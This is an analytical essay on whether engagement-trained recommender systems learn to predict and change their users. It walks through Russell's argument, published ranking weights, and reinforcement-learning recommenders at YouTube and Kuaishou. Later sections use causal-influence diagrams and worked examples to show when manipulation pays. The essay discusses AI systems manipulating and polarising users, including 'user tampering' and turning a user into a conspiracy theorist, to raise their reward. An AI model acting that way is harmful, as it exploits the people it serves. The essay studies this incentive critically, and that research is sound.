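# Do engagement-optimising recommender systems learn to predict and change their users?

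## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user of a platform. Billions of people use feeds filled by recommenders, and one platform may run many of them. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) lists advertisements, comment sections, notifications and autoplay alongside the feed itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that these systems not only find out what people like but have also learned to change people, because changed people click more. Some researchers who study the risks of AI cite this as an early, real case of a machine pursuing a narrow objective by influencing human minds. The case combines several claims that need quite different evidence.

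### How a feed picks the next video

Ruth, who mostly watches videos about bread-baking and football, opens a video app. The app holds too many videos to weigh each one carefully, so it works in the stages that *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes. Moderation removes videos that break the platform's rules. A fast first pass then narrows the rest to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit Ruth at that moment. A ranking model scores each candidate, typically with a weighted combination of predictions (whether she will click, whether she will share, how long she will stay) and other signals such as the source's credibility. A last pass compares the top videos with one another, so that ten near-identical football clips do not fill the screen. What Ruth does next becomes training data for later versions of the system.

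Engagement is recorded behaviour that platforms count as use, such as a user's clicks, likes and time spent. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) define it as an action a user takes on an item, and they include watch time. They classify return visits separately as retention, but engagement in the broader sense includes those too. Platforms funded by advertising have an obvious reason to want more engagement, and Moehring and colleagues add that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use.

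Ruth's user state is everything about her that affects what she will later do on the app, such as her tiredness, her fondness for football, her opinion of the local council and her habit of opening the app at ten. A preference shift is a lasting change in what she wants or chooses. From the outside, it looks a lot like the model getting a better estimate of what she wanted all along. If the feed shows her more sourdough in March than it did in January, she may have come to like sourdough more, or the model may have learned that she already liked it.

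Engineers can train a recommender to maximise only the immediate response to each video or session, which makes it a myopic system. Or they can use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that maximise reward accumulated over time. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) traces the method to a draughts program that its creator, Arthur Samuel, demonstrated on television in 1956. A draughts player who looks ahead will give up a piece now for a better position later. Similarly, a long-horizon recommender, trained on engagement summed over days or weeks, can in principle give up clicks now for more engagement later.

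Before releasing a new version to everyone, the company usually runs an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. Cunningham and colleagues say these launch experiments typically last one to two weeks, while comparisons used to judge a team's work run for six to twelve months. The company keeps the version with the best metrics and repeats the process. This repeated choice, outer-loop selection, can favour effects that are not in any model's training objective.

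### Russell's argument

Russell made the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Freitas-Groff quotes the passage in a sceptical blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* The argument has the following steps.

1. Designers typically build content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the algorithm presents.
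2. A user whose choices are easy to forecast will click on more of what she gets, so a click-maximiser does better with predictable users.
3. People with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on.
4. The user's mind is part of the environment that the algorithm's choices affect.
5. An algorithm that learns to maximise its reward will therefore learn to alter that mind. In Russell's words, "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable."

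To illustrate the second step, suppose Ruth wants football on half her evenings and baking on the other half, and the app has no way to distinguish them. She clicks on 60% of the videos that match her mood and none of the others. Whatever mix of the two the app shows, she clicks on 30% of its videos on average. If she came to want football every evening, the app would get clicks on 60% by showing only football, even though her appetite for video had not grown.

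Predictability can't be the full explanation, though, because a person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the platform. Russell's other formulations avoid this problem. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, he speaks of people becoming more susceptible to clicking on future content. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, describes an incentive to shift preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. In both formulations, some user states yield more engagement than others, and a recommender may be able to move people into them.

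The rest of the argument does not depend on the step about extremism, which Russell's testimony supports with "common sense". If that step turned out to be false, a recommender might still be rewarded for changing its users in some other direction, such as by making them devoted to baking, but the argument would no longer support the prediction of political polarisation.

The argument has a larger gap between its first step and its last. The book defines click-through in terms of the videos on the screen now. That definition doesn't reward tonight's choice for a click next month, so the algorithm gets no reward for having changed Ruth. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell supplies the missing premise, that the algorithm learns a policy (a rule for choosing the next item given the history so far) that maximises the long-term rate of clicking. Whether deployed recommenders fit that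 description depends on how companies train them, which reasoning alone can't settle.

Russell's confidence varies with the occasion. In a written statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, he lists recommenders that gradually modify people's preferences and personalities among the risks from existing AI systems. In the interview, he calls the available data suggestive but not conclusive. He bases the claim on theory and simulations in his 2023 testimony, and blames the lack of large-scale experiments on the companies' secrecy.

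### Why recommenders stand in for a more general worry

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain subgoals help with almost any final goal, so capable agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates it with Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A machine built only to fetch coffee would have a reason to stay switched on, even though nobody gave it that goal. Other such subgoals are acquiring resources and getting other agents to do what one wants. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the thesis combines the claim that something would serve an agent's goals with the claim that the agent will pursue it. He points out that money would serve most of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank. Tarsney (2025), in *Will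 artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the thesis as it applies to power, but thinks it may not predict much unless one knows the agent's goals.

Recommenders fit the pattern of instrumental convergence because changing users can help a recommender meet its objective even if no engineer wrote "change the user" into that objective. A user who is easier to keep engaged produces more clicks, minutes or subscriptions, whichever the company counts. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) makes the connection explicit, using a causal diagram to argue that shifting a user's opinions is an instrumental goal for a recommender trained on long-term engagement. Unlike most examples of this pattern, recommenders are already used by a large part of humanity.

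Thorstad's distinction also applies here, but for reasons other than moral scruples. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that an incentive exists when a behaviour would increase the reward a system receives in training, and that the system may still never act on it. It may have too little data, training or capacity, or training may settle on a decent strategy and never find the better one. An instrumental incentive depends on the objective and the world, so showing that one exists doesn't show that a system has learned to act on it.

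### Four claims

People use "manipulation" for any of the following, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The system predicts user states.
2. The system exploits them.
3. The system changes them.
4. The system changes them because the change raises engagement.

Prediction does not strictly have to come before change. A chart of popular songs that is the same for everyone involves no prediction about Ruth, but it may still change her taste, since people tend to grow fond of what they see and hear often. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, describe how this tendency combines with recommenders' promotion of what is already popular, making users more alike.

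The claim that recommender systems learn to predict their users has a thin version and a thick one. The thin version is that the system has learned something about individual users, which is hard to deny for any recommender that beats a popularity chart. Russell himself says that to the algorithm each person is "simply a click history". The thick version, human modelling, is that the system forms internal representations that predict how a person will feel, choose or act. Researchers could test for this by asking users about their mood, checking whether a simple classifier can read the answers off the model's internal activations, and seeing whether ranking gets worse when they erase that information. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a precedent in agents trained to play capture-the-flag, where researchers found internal activity corresponding to the status of the flag. It would count against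 the thick version if a recommender's internals represented only which videos tend to go together. Even the thin version would fail if a user's own history did not make the predictions more accurate.

Exploitation means using predictions about Ruth's state to choose what she sees, in a way that raises engagement at her expense. The usual standard for "expense" is what she would choose on reflection. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes the worry as algorithms that optimise reactive behaviour even where it departs from reflective preferences. An audit study, which tests a recommender from outside, could run two automated accounts that differ only in that one lingers on videos about insomnia. If that account's feed fills up with insomnia videos, the system is responding to the cue, but an automated account can't be harmed, and only real people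 can report whether they wanted the videos. The claim would be weaker if the feeds stayed the same, or if users said the next day that they were glad of what they got. A feed that shows outrage to everyone is more ambiguous. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it consistent with recommenders having learned which features of a post provoke anger, but the dynamics of social networks and of supply and demand could also produce it.

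The natural evidence for change is a randomised experiment that gives people different feeds and then measures what they want or believe, preferably outside the app and some time after the feeds have gone back to normal. Measurements inside the app can mislead because, as Ashton and Franklin point out, a system that serves its users very well may produce the same data as one that has altered its users to suit it. Freitas-Groff adds that a feed can change what Ruth watches without changing what she wants, simply by informing her of a channel she had never heard of.

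People change even without a recommender, so a test of the claim also needs a baseline. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender should mean random videos, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no platform at all. Each baseline can give a different answer. If well-measured groups on different feeds ended up wanting the same things, that would be evidence against the claim, at least for those feeds. A null result from a short or small experiment is weaker evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom shift attitudes such as well-being or polarisation enough for typical experiments to detect.

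The fourth claim is about why a recommender has its effect. "Because" means that training, or the company through its A/B tests, selected this way of recommending for the engagement that users produced after it changed them. This can happen without anyone planning it. When an interviewer asked Russell whether someone had built polarisation into the algorithms, he called it a by-product, meaning that the companies did not intend it. He still thinks the algorithms learned to change people to get clicks, so his use of "by-product" includes the effect described in claim (4). In the stricter sense, a by-product is a change that the recommender causes but that played no part in its selection.

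The most direct test would train two recommenders on the same data, rewarding only one for later engagement, and compare what happens to their users. The claim has strong support if only the system rewarded for later engagement moves people into states in which they watch more, and it gives up some immediate clicks to do so. A second experiment would alter the reward so that changing users no longer increased it, then retrain the system and check whether it stopped changing them. The claim is weaker if a system trained only on immediate engagement changes users just as much, or if changed users engage no more than before. Even the comparison between the two systems needs care, because a company may have chosen the short-term system's settings through years of A/B tests, which may have favoured settings that raise later engagement. Outsiders can rarely run these experiments because they need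 the platform's permission.

### Why a changed user is not enough

Suppose the app predicts that Ruth will watch an angry clip about the council for four minutes and a baking video for three. A myopic system shows her the angry clip. It does the same the next evening, and after three months she is angrier about the council and watches such clips for six minutes at a time. A good randomised experiment with enough people like Ruth would show that the recommender changed them and that the change raised engagement. But the system picked each clip because it predicted that she would watch it for longer than the alternative. The prospect of a later rise to six minutes played no part in the choice, and the system would have chosen the same clip for a viewer whose opinions never changed.

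Now suppose the angry clip would hold Ruth for only two minutes at first, but for six after ten evenings of such clips. A myopic system would keep showing baking clips, which still hold her for three minutes. Over thirty evenings, baking clips yield 90 minutes of viewing, while angry clips yield 140 (ten evenings at two minutes and twenty at six). A long-horizon system that has learned this pattern will show the angry clips despite the early loss. If researchers found a deployed recommender doing this, they would have evidence for claim (4). Measuring Ruth's anger could not provide that evidence, because in the original case both kinds of system show her the same clips.

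The difference matters beyond social media. If claim (4) holds for systems that represent a person only as a list of clicks, then a system can learn to change people without understanding them, as long as doing so increases its reward and it has enough data to discover that. More capable systems trained on the same kind of signal would have the same incentive and be better able to act on it. Russell expects future algorithms that know people have minds to be much more effective at changing them, and concludes "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". Thorstad doubts this extrapolation. He grants that simply instructing a system to maximise watch time can go badly wrong, but thinks it is an unargued assumption that advanced systems would need such crude goals, given how much moral understanding language models already show.

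The answer also affects what platforms should do. If recommenders show angry clips because they hold attention tonight, training on long-term metrics might help. Carroll, Chan and colleagues report that many platforms seemed to be considering reinforcement learning for this purpose, and that reducing clickbait was one of the original motives. But such training would also reward a recommender for changing Ruth in ways that improve those metrics.

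## What are feed and video recommenders trained to predict and maximise?

In the best-documented feeds, a model predicts how one user will react to one post or video, and the company turns those predictions into a score. Some companies have also trained recommenders on what users do later, over the next few videos or the following days. That training gives these recommenders the long-term objective that Russell's argument depends on, though they may control only one stage of the pipeline.

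### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X (formerly Twitter) publishes code for its For You feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 version, traces one request through it. When Ruth opens the feed, a component called Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts she follows, and another, Phoenix, finds promising posts from other accounts. Together they gather a few thousand candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, posts she has already seen and posts from people she has blocked (Antipov 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*).

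Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions for each remaining post. Its ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it uses Ruth's recent behaviour and a stored representation of her that it has learned over time. Most of the predictions are probabilities that she will take a particular action, such as liking the post, replying to it, reporting it, copying its link or muting its author. A few are quantities, such as the number of seconds she will spend looking at it. The ranking code multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.

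The system then adjusts the sum to get the final score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep at least 25%. Posts from accounts Ruth doesn't follow keep 75%. Another step separates posts that are too similar. The top fifty go through visibility checks for things like spam and abuse, and Ruth gets thirty-five.

A user's reactions are skewed as training data because they cover only what earlier versions of the system showed her. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe the same problem at YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. They collected new data every few hours, and most users had seen only a tiny fraction of the videos on offer.

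### Working out one score

Weighted sums of this kind are older than X's current code. In 2021 a reporter at the New York Times obtained "TikTok Algo 101", which Carrigan (2021), in *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm*, describes as a guide by engineers in Beijing for nontechnical colleagues. It gave this simplified formula for scoring a video:

$$P_{like}V_{like} + P_{comment}V_{comment} + E_{playtime}V_{playtime} + P_{play}V_{play}$$

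The Times did not define the terms. The natural reading, given in *What Makes TikTok Tick*, is that each P is a predicted probability, E is an estimated playing time, and each V is the value the company places on the behaviour. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document, called the approach "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He attributed TikTok's advantage to its huge volumes of data and highly engaged users, in comments reproduced in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021).

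CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* gives the engagement weights that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found in a file accompanying Twitter's 2023 code release. If a retweet counts as 1, a like counts as 0.5, a reply as 27, and a reply that the post's author responds to as 75. These weights are no longer current.

Suppose that in 2023 Ruth's feed has two candidates, a friend's photo of a loaf and an angry post about the council. The model gives her a 20% chance of liking the loaf, 1% of retweeting it, 0.5% of replying, and 0.2% of replying and getting an answer. For the council post, the same four chances are 4%, 2%, 3% and 0.3%. (These probabilities are invented.)

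- Loaf: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.005 × 27 + 0.002 × 75 = 0.395
- Council: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 27 + 0.003 × 75 = 1.075

Ruth is five times as likely to like the loaf, yet the council post wins easily, mostly because she might argue underneath it.

X's August 2026 weights are still 0.5 for a like and 1 for a repost, but only 5 for an ordinary reply. With just those three terms, the loaf post scores 0.135 and the council post 0.19. Antipov reports a penalty weight of −43.2 on the probability that the user will press "not interested". If that probability is 0.01% for the loaf post and 0.2% for the council post, the scores become about 0.13 and 0.10, and the loaf post ranks higher. The same penalty would have made little difference to the 2023 result.

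Ruth's predicted behaviour is the same in every version of this example. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company decide how much a reply counts compared with a like, so a perfectly accurate model could serve very different feeds depending on the weights they choose.

### What X's latest code discloses

X's earlier releases contained mostly a demonstration version of the ranking model. On 13 August 2026, according to Antipov, the company added the working weights, the filtering code and the code it uses to train and run Phoenix. The largest weight on any common action was 20, for copying a post's link. Reporting a post had a weight of −234, which led some readers to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

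The developers corrected this the next day. The weight is multiplied by the chance that this viewer will report the post, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. A typical report term is therefore less than half the size of a typical like term. Large weights on rare actions partly compensate for their rarity, so the list of weights isn't a ranking of what X values most.

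The numbers also change quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted that Twitter had already updated its 2023 file once since releasing the code. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracks the "not interested" penalty through four changes, from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December. The weight on a like rose proportionally more over the same period, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. The December code also labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, predicted replies to a labelled post no longer count towards its score. Mick thinks this change is probably live but couldn't confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code.

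X may put more emphasis on reading in future. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading posts, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). In August each predicted second of viewing added only 0.004 to a post's score.

### Training on the immediate response

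A recommender's objective can change substantially without covering a longer period, as YouTube's history shows. For years its recommender favoured videos that users were likely to click on, and creators responded with exaggerated titles and salacious thumbnails. In March 2012 YouTube gave more weight to watch time. Within weeks total watch time was growing even though the number of views was falling, according to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). The change penalised misleading thumbnails, because disappointed viewers leave early, but watch time can be as short-term a measure as clicks. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), which reports a live test at YouTube, calls the existing ranker "myopic".

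Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with about 400 million daily users, estimates how long a user would watch each candidate video if the app recommended it. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) describes the model that does this in the app's ranking stage. People tend to spend more seconds on long videos than on short ones regardless of how much they like them, and the paper's method tries to remove that distortion. Kuaishou tested the new method against alternatives for 24 hours, with each version running on 5% of users, and then deployed it.

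Even a single app can have different objectives for different screens. *KuaiRand* (2022) describes fifteen settings in which Kuaishou recommends videos, each with its own objectives and recommendation policy. Clicks are the critical signal of interest when users choose from several video covers, but viewing time becomes more informative when the app shows one video after another.

X's published score also belongs in this group, since every term concerns the user's reaction to the post in front of her. So does TikTok's 2021 formula, although the same document gave the company's "ultimate goal" as more daily users, achieved through retention and time spent in the app. The formula could still serve that goal if engineers choose values of V that improve retention in A/B tests. The model would then be myopic, but the company would be selecting it for its effect on retention.

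### Training on what users do later

Former and current employees told the New York Times that YouTube's neural networks tended to pigeonhole users, who eventually got bored. Google's researchers therefore wondered whether steering people into other parts of YouTube would keep them engaged for longer.

The system that Chen and colleagues built treats recommendation as a sequence of moves. After each video, a neural network updates a list of numbers that stands for the user's current state. Its inputs are the videos that earned some reward, plus context such as the device and the time. From that state, the system assigns a probability to each of millions of videos. The reward comes from signals such as clicks and watch time, which the researchers treat as indicators of "user satisfaction". Training uses a method called REINFORCE, and each logged recommendation contributes roughly this to the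 update:

$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)} \; R_t \; \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $s_t$ is the user's state and $a_t$ is the recommended video. $R_t$ is the total reward from that video and everything after it, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor, $\gamma$. $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction in which to adjust the model to make that recommendation more likely. If Ruth watches a video about sourdough and then six more about baking, $R_t$ for the sourdough video includes rewards from all seven, with the later ones counting less.

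The fraction corrects for the skew in the logs by comparing how likely the new system is to choose the video ($\pi$) with how likely the older systems were ($\beta$). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a simulation from the YouTube work that shows why this correction is needed. Ten items are worth from 1 to 10, and the old system shows the worst ones most often. The new system ends up choosing middling items without the correction, because the best ones hardly appear in its data, but finds the item worth 10 when the correction is applied.

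Chen and colleagues correct for the current video but not for the ones after it, because multiplying many such fractions together would make the estimates very unstable. $R_t$ therefore reflects what users did while the older systems chose the subsequent videos. The new system can learn that showing a first sourdough video increases reward under the existing feed. It gets much less information about the value of showing angry clips for ten evenings if no earlier version did that. Retraining reduces this limitation, since each version's choices enter the logs for the next. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) addresses it more directly by applying the correction across several consecutive recommendations.

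The YouTube system was also only a candidate generator, one of several feeding the same pipeline. But Minmin Chen said in a February 2019 talk that it was YouTube's most successful launch in two years and had raised views across the site by nearly 1%. "We can really lead the users toward a different state," she said, contrasting this with recommending familiar content. A YouTube spokesman confirmed to the New York Times that the company used reinforcement learning but disputed that it was the most successful change. He said its purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by offsetting a bias towards popular videos.

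Chen's remark shows that at least one designer saw leading users to a different "state" as part of the system's purpose. It may not be an admission that YouTube had learned to change people's preferences, though it is often read that way. In her paper, a user's state is the system's running summary of the user's interests, and it changes whenever the user watches something new. Leading Ruth to a different state could mean giving her a taste for something, or just introducing her to a subject she would always have enjoyed.

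*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* describes a separate YouTube experiment that replaced the ranker's short-term engagement score with an estimate of long-term value, the total engagement expected over a period capped at a set number of days. For each video, the system multiplied the probability that the user would choose it by the long-term value expected if she did. The training data linked each visit to YouTube's start page with the same user's next visit, so the estimate of a video's value could include engagement after she left and came back.

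Facebook built a reinforcement learning platform called Horizon, and according to Freitas-Groff's blog post on preference change, the company had at least experimented with using deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. Notifications are a natural place to try this because they are meant to affect what people do when they aren't looking at the app.

In this literature, even long-term objectives can cover quite a short period. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) found in live experiments that a discount factor of 0.95 worked best for watch time. At that setting, a minute of viewing fourteen recommendations later counts for about half as much as a minute now, and after ninety recommendations it counts for 1%. *KuaiRand* reports average use of Kuaishou at 128 minutes a day, so ninety short videos could easily be one day's viewing. Looking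 ahead did not help with interactions, for which the best discount factor was 0, the myopic setting.

The clearest documented case of a longer-term objective is also at Kuaishou. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that optimises for users returning to the app. This is harder than optimising watch time because the reward arrives late, depends on much besides the app, and can't be attributed to any one video. If a user comes back on Tuesday, it could be because of any of the eighty clips she saw on Monday, or because her train was late and she had time to fill. Cai and colleagues report that the system significantly improved retention, and that Kuaishou had fully launched it and run it "for a long time".

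That result answers one objection to Russell's argument, namely that real recommenders only ever maximise the next click. At least one very large platform has rewarded a deployed recommender for return visits. The result doesn't show whether the system increased return visits by finding videos that people liked or by changing what they liked.

### Generating the next video from a history

Since 2025 Kuaishou has been replacing much of the traditional pipeline with generative recommenders, which work somewhat like language models. Each video gets a short code made of tokens. A transformer takes the codes for a user's past behaviour and generates the codes of videos to show next, so a single model can both gather and rank candidates.

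This gives the system a long memory, but not necessarily a long horizon. A model could use a year of Ruth's history and still be optimised only for her next reaction. X's Phoenix, for example, relies heavily on behaviour histories, and *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes the company as saying it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". But Phoenix's published weights all apply to the current post. A generative recommender's objective depends on the reward its engineers add.

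*OneRec* (2025) introduced Kuaishou's generative recommender and tested it against the existing multi-stage system. A model with about 1 billion parameters raised total watch time by 1.21%. Further training to favour outputs that users were predicted to prefer increased the gain to 1.68%. In the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the generative model alone roughly matched the old system on the main Kuaishou app, raising time in the app by 0.01%. When a reward model chose among its outputs, the gain rose to 0.54%, so most of the improvement came from selecting for the reward.

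Later work refined the approach. *PROMISE* (2026) added a model that scores partly generated recommendations and steers the search towards better ones. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), which covers Kuaishou's Brazilian app, Kwai, added separate generators for watch time, sharing and new videos. Where the table gives two figures, they are for Kuaishou and its lighter version, Kuaishou Lite.

| Source | Compared with | Test | Reported change |
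|---|---|---|---|
| *OneRec* | Multi-stage pipeline | 1% of main traffic | Watch time +1.68% |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Existing production system | 5% of traffic, one week | Time in app +0.54% and +1.24%; seven-day lifetime +0.05% and +0.08% |
| *PROMISE* | Generative model with ordinary search | 5% of users on each app, one week | Time in app per user +0.12% and +0.16% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | OneRec with a single generator | 7.3% of devices, one week | Time in app per device +0.37%; users retained on day seven +0.19% |

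"Seven-day lifetime" is Kuaishou's measure of retention over a week. Kuaishou treats a 0.1% increase in time spent in the app as statistically significant. A 0.54% increase on 128 minutes a day is about 40 seconds per user, or more than four million hours a day across 400 million people.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) also found that views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite when OneRec-V2 handled all requests in a test's experimental group. By February 2026, OneRec-V2 was the production system, and *PIT* (2026) tested another refinement against it for 24 days. Kuaishou still judged new versions mainly by time in the app and seven-day lifetime, though the reward used to train them may differ from these metrics. On Kwai in Brazil, generated candidates made up 57% of what users saw, but they still went through conventional ranking stages.

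### What companies have not published

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own successes, often for a conference audience. A paper can show that a platform ran a system at a particular time and counted the result as a gain, but it rarely shows what share of the feed the system controlled, how its reward was combined with others, or whether the company still uses it. For example, YouTube's documented use of reinforcement learning in 2019 doesn't establish what its recommender maximises in 2026.

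IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) reported in July that Meta kept its recommendation system closed and that YouTube relied mainly on access programmes for researchers. Facebook's weights for "meaningful social interactions" became public through leaks. Musk promised that independent auditors would check whether X's live system matches its published code, though X had not named any at the time.

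The published weights also don't show how the company chose them. X's code documents one change from start to finish, a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts by people who the user follows and who follow back. For the other weights, the reasons are less clear. Copying a link has a weight of 20, partly because it is rare, but outsiders can't tell whether X chose 20 over 10 because it led to more copied links that evening or more users the following month.

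## When does maximising engagement reward changing the user?

A recommender can gain from changing Ruth only if what she does after the change counts towards its reward. Even then, the gain has to exceed the clicks the recommender loses by changing her.

### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to work out which variables a system has a reason to observe and which it has a reason to control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to a recommender that chooses a series of posts. The diagram has five parts: the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, the posts it chooses, the user's opinions after seeing them, and her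 clicks, which are the reward. The system uses its model to choose posts, which affect clicks directly, because some posts are more appealing than others, and indirectly, by changing opinions that affect what she clicks on.

A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable $X$ if it can affect $X$ and $X$ in turn affects its reward. Formally, if $R$ is the reward and $o$ is what the system observes before it chooses, the incentive exists when every optimal policy satisfies

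$$\mathbb{E}[R(X_d) \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[R \mid o]$$

The right-hand side is the reward the system expects. The left-hand side is the reward it would expect if $X$ took the value that decision $d$ would have given it, while the decision's other effects stayed as they were. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through $X$, to the reward. Ruth's later opinions are on such a chain. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses a similar diagram to explain "user tampering", in which a simulated recommender polarises users early on so that its later recommendations succeed more often.

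Ruth's original opinions are not on the chain, because no post can change what she thought beforehand. They do have value of information, meaning the system could choose better posts if it knew them. Every engagement objective, however short-term, therefore gives a recommender a reason to predict Ruth's state. The recommender has a reason to change that state only if the objective counts engagement after the change. Even a very quick change can meet this condition, such as when a thumbnail alarms her enough to make her click.

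The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show how strong one incentive is compared with another, because that comparison requires numbers.

### When a worse video pays

Suppose Ruth starts in state A, where she clicks on the best available video, about bread, with probability 0.5 and on a clip about the council with probability 0.4. But seeing the clip moves her, with probability $p$, into a lasting state B, where she follows the council's quarrels and clicks on 80% of what the app shows her. A myopic system never picks the clip, because she is less likely to click on it than on the bread video.

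Now count clicks over $T$ videos. If the system always shows the best video for state A, it expects $0.5T$ clicks. If it shows the council clip once and the best available videos after that, it expects

$$0.4 + (T-1)(0.5 + 0.3p)$$

The clip costs 0.1 clicks at the start and adds $0.3p$ to each later step, so it pays when

$$p > \frac{1}{3(T-1)}$$

| Videos counted ($T$) | The clip pays if $p$ exceeds |
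|---|---|
| 1 | (it never pays) |
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 1/30 |
| 101 | 1/300 |

Many systems discount later rewards instead of ignoring those beyond a fixed number of steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, which worked best for watch time in Kuaishou's experiments, the threshold is about 1 in 57. So a system that optimises less than a day ahead can gain from a clip that changes only 1 in 50 viewers.

Whether the system has an incentive to change Ruth depends on the definition. With $T = 2$ and $p = 0.1$, the best policy is to show bread both times, and Ruth stays as she was. Her state still meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive, because the system would gain if it could have the clip's effect on her without losing clicks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires every optimal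 policy to make people's preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. By that definition, the incentive appears only above the threshold.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general version of the result for a simple class of models, in which a change to the user is certain and irreversible. If the changed user yields more reward per step in the long run, the system always has an incentive to change the user when its horizon is long enough. In their example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video loses 100 points because Bob dislikes it, and each later one earns 100 because he has come to like them. The total reward is zero after the second video and positive from the third.

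A longer horizon can also remove an incentive. Suppose a misleading title gets a click with probability 0.6, but with probability $q$ it makes Ruth distrust the app, so that she clicks on only 30% of later videos. A myopic system shows it every time. A system that maximises clicks over 101 videos avoids it if $q$ is above 1 in 200. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to make this point, and conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to eliminate every incentive to influence people.

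### Could training find so small an effect?

At $p = 1/300$, the council clip raises Ruth's later click rate from 0.5 to 0.501. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the usual rule for how many independent observations each arm of an experiment needs, at 5% significance and 80% power:

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one observation, which is 0.25 for a click with probability one half. Detecting a difference of 0.001 takes four million observations per arm. The clip's immediate effect, a drop in click probability from 0.5 to 0.4, takes only 400 to detect, so evidence against the clip accumulates ten thousand times faster than evidence for it.

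Four million is not many for a large platform. If each person watches a hundred videos after the clip, about 42,000 people per group would be enough, or about 200,000 if people's ordinary click rates vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. *Weight Coding* (2026) reports live tests with around ten million users per group for about a week. A company that suspected the clip had this effect could easily check.

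The problem is harder for a recommender in training, because its training doesn't single out one clip to test. Ruth sees hundreds of other videos between the council clip and a click next Tuesday, and any of them may have affected her. Working out which earlier choices caused later rewards is called credit assignment. *From Clicks to Conversions* (2020) contrasts recommendation with a medical trial, in which doctors give a treatment or a placebo and then watch what happens without intervening again. Most systems that optimise for sales have avoided the problem by crediting the last click before the purchase. A video app that did the same would give the council clip no credit for anything Ruth did later.

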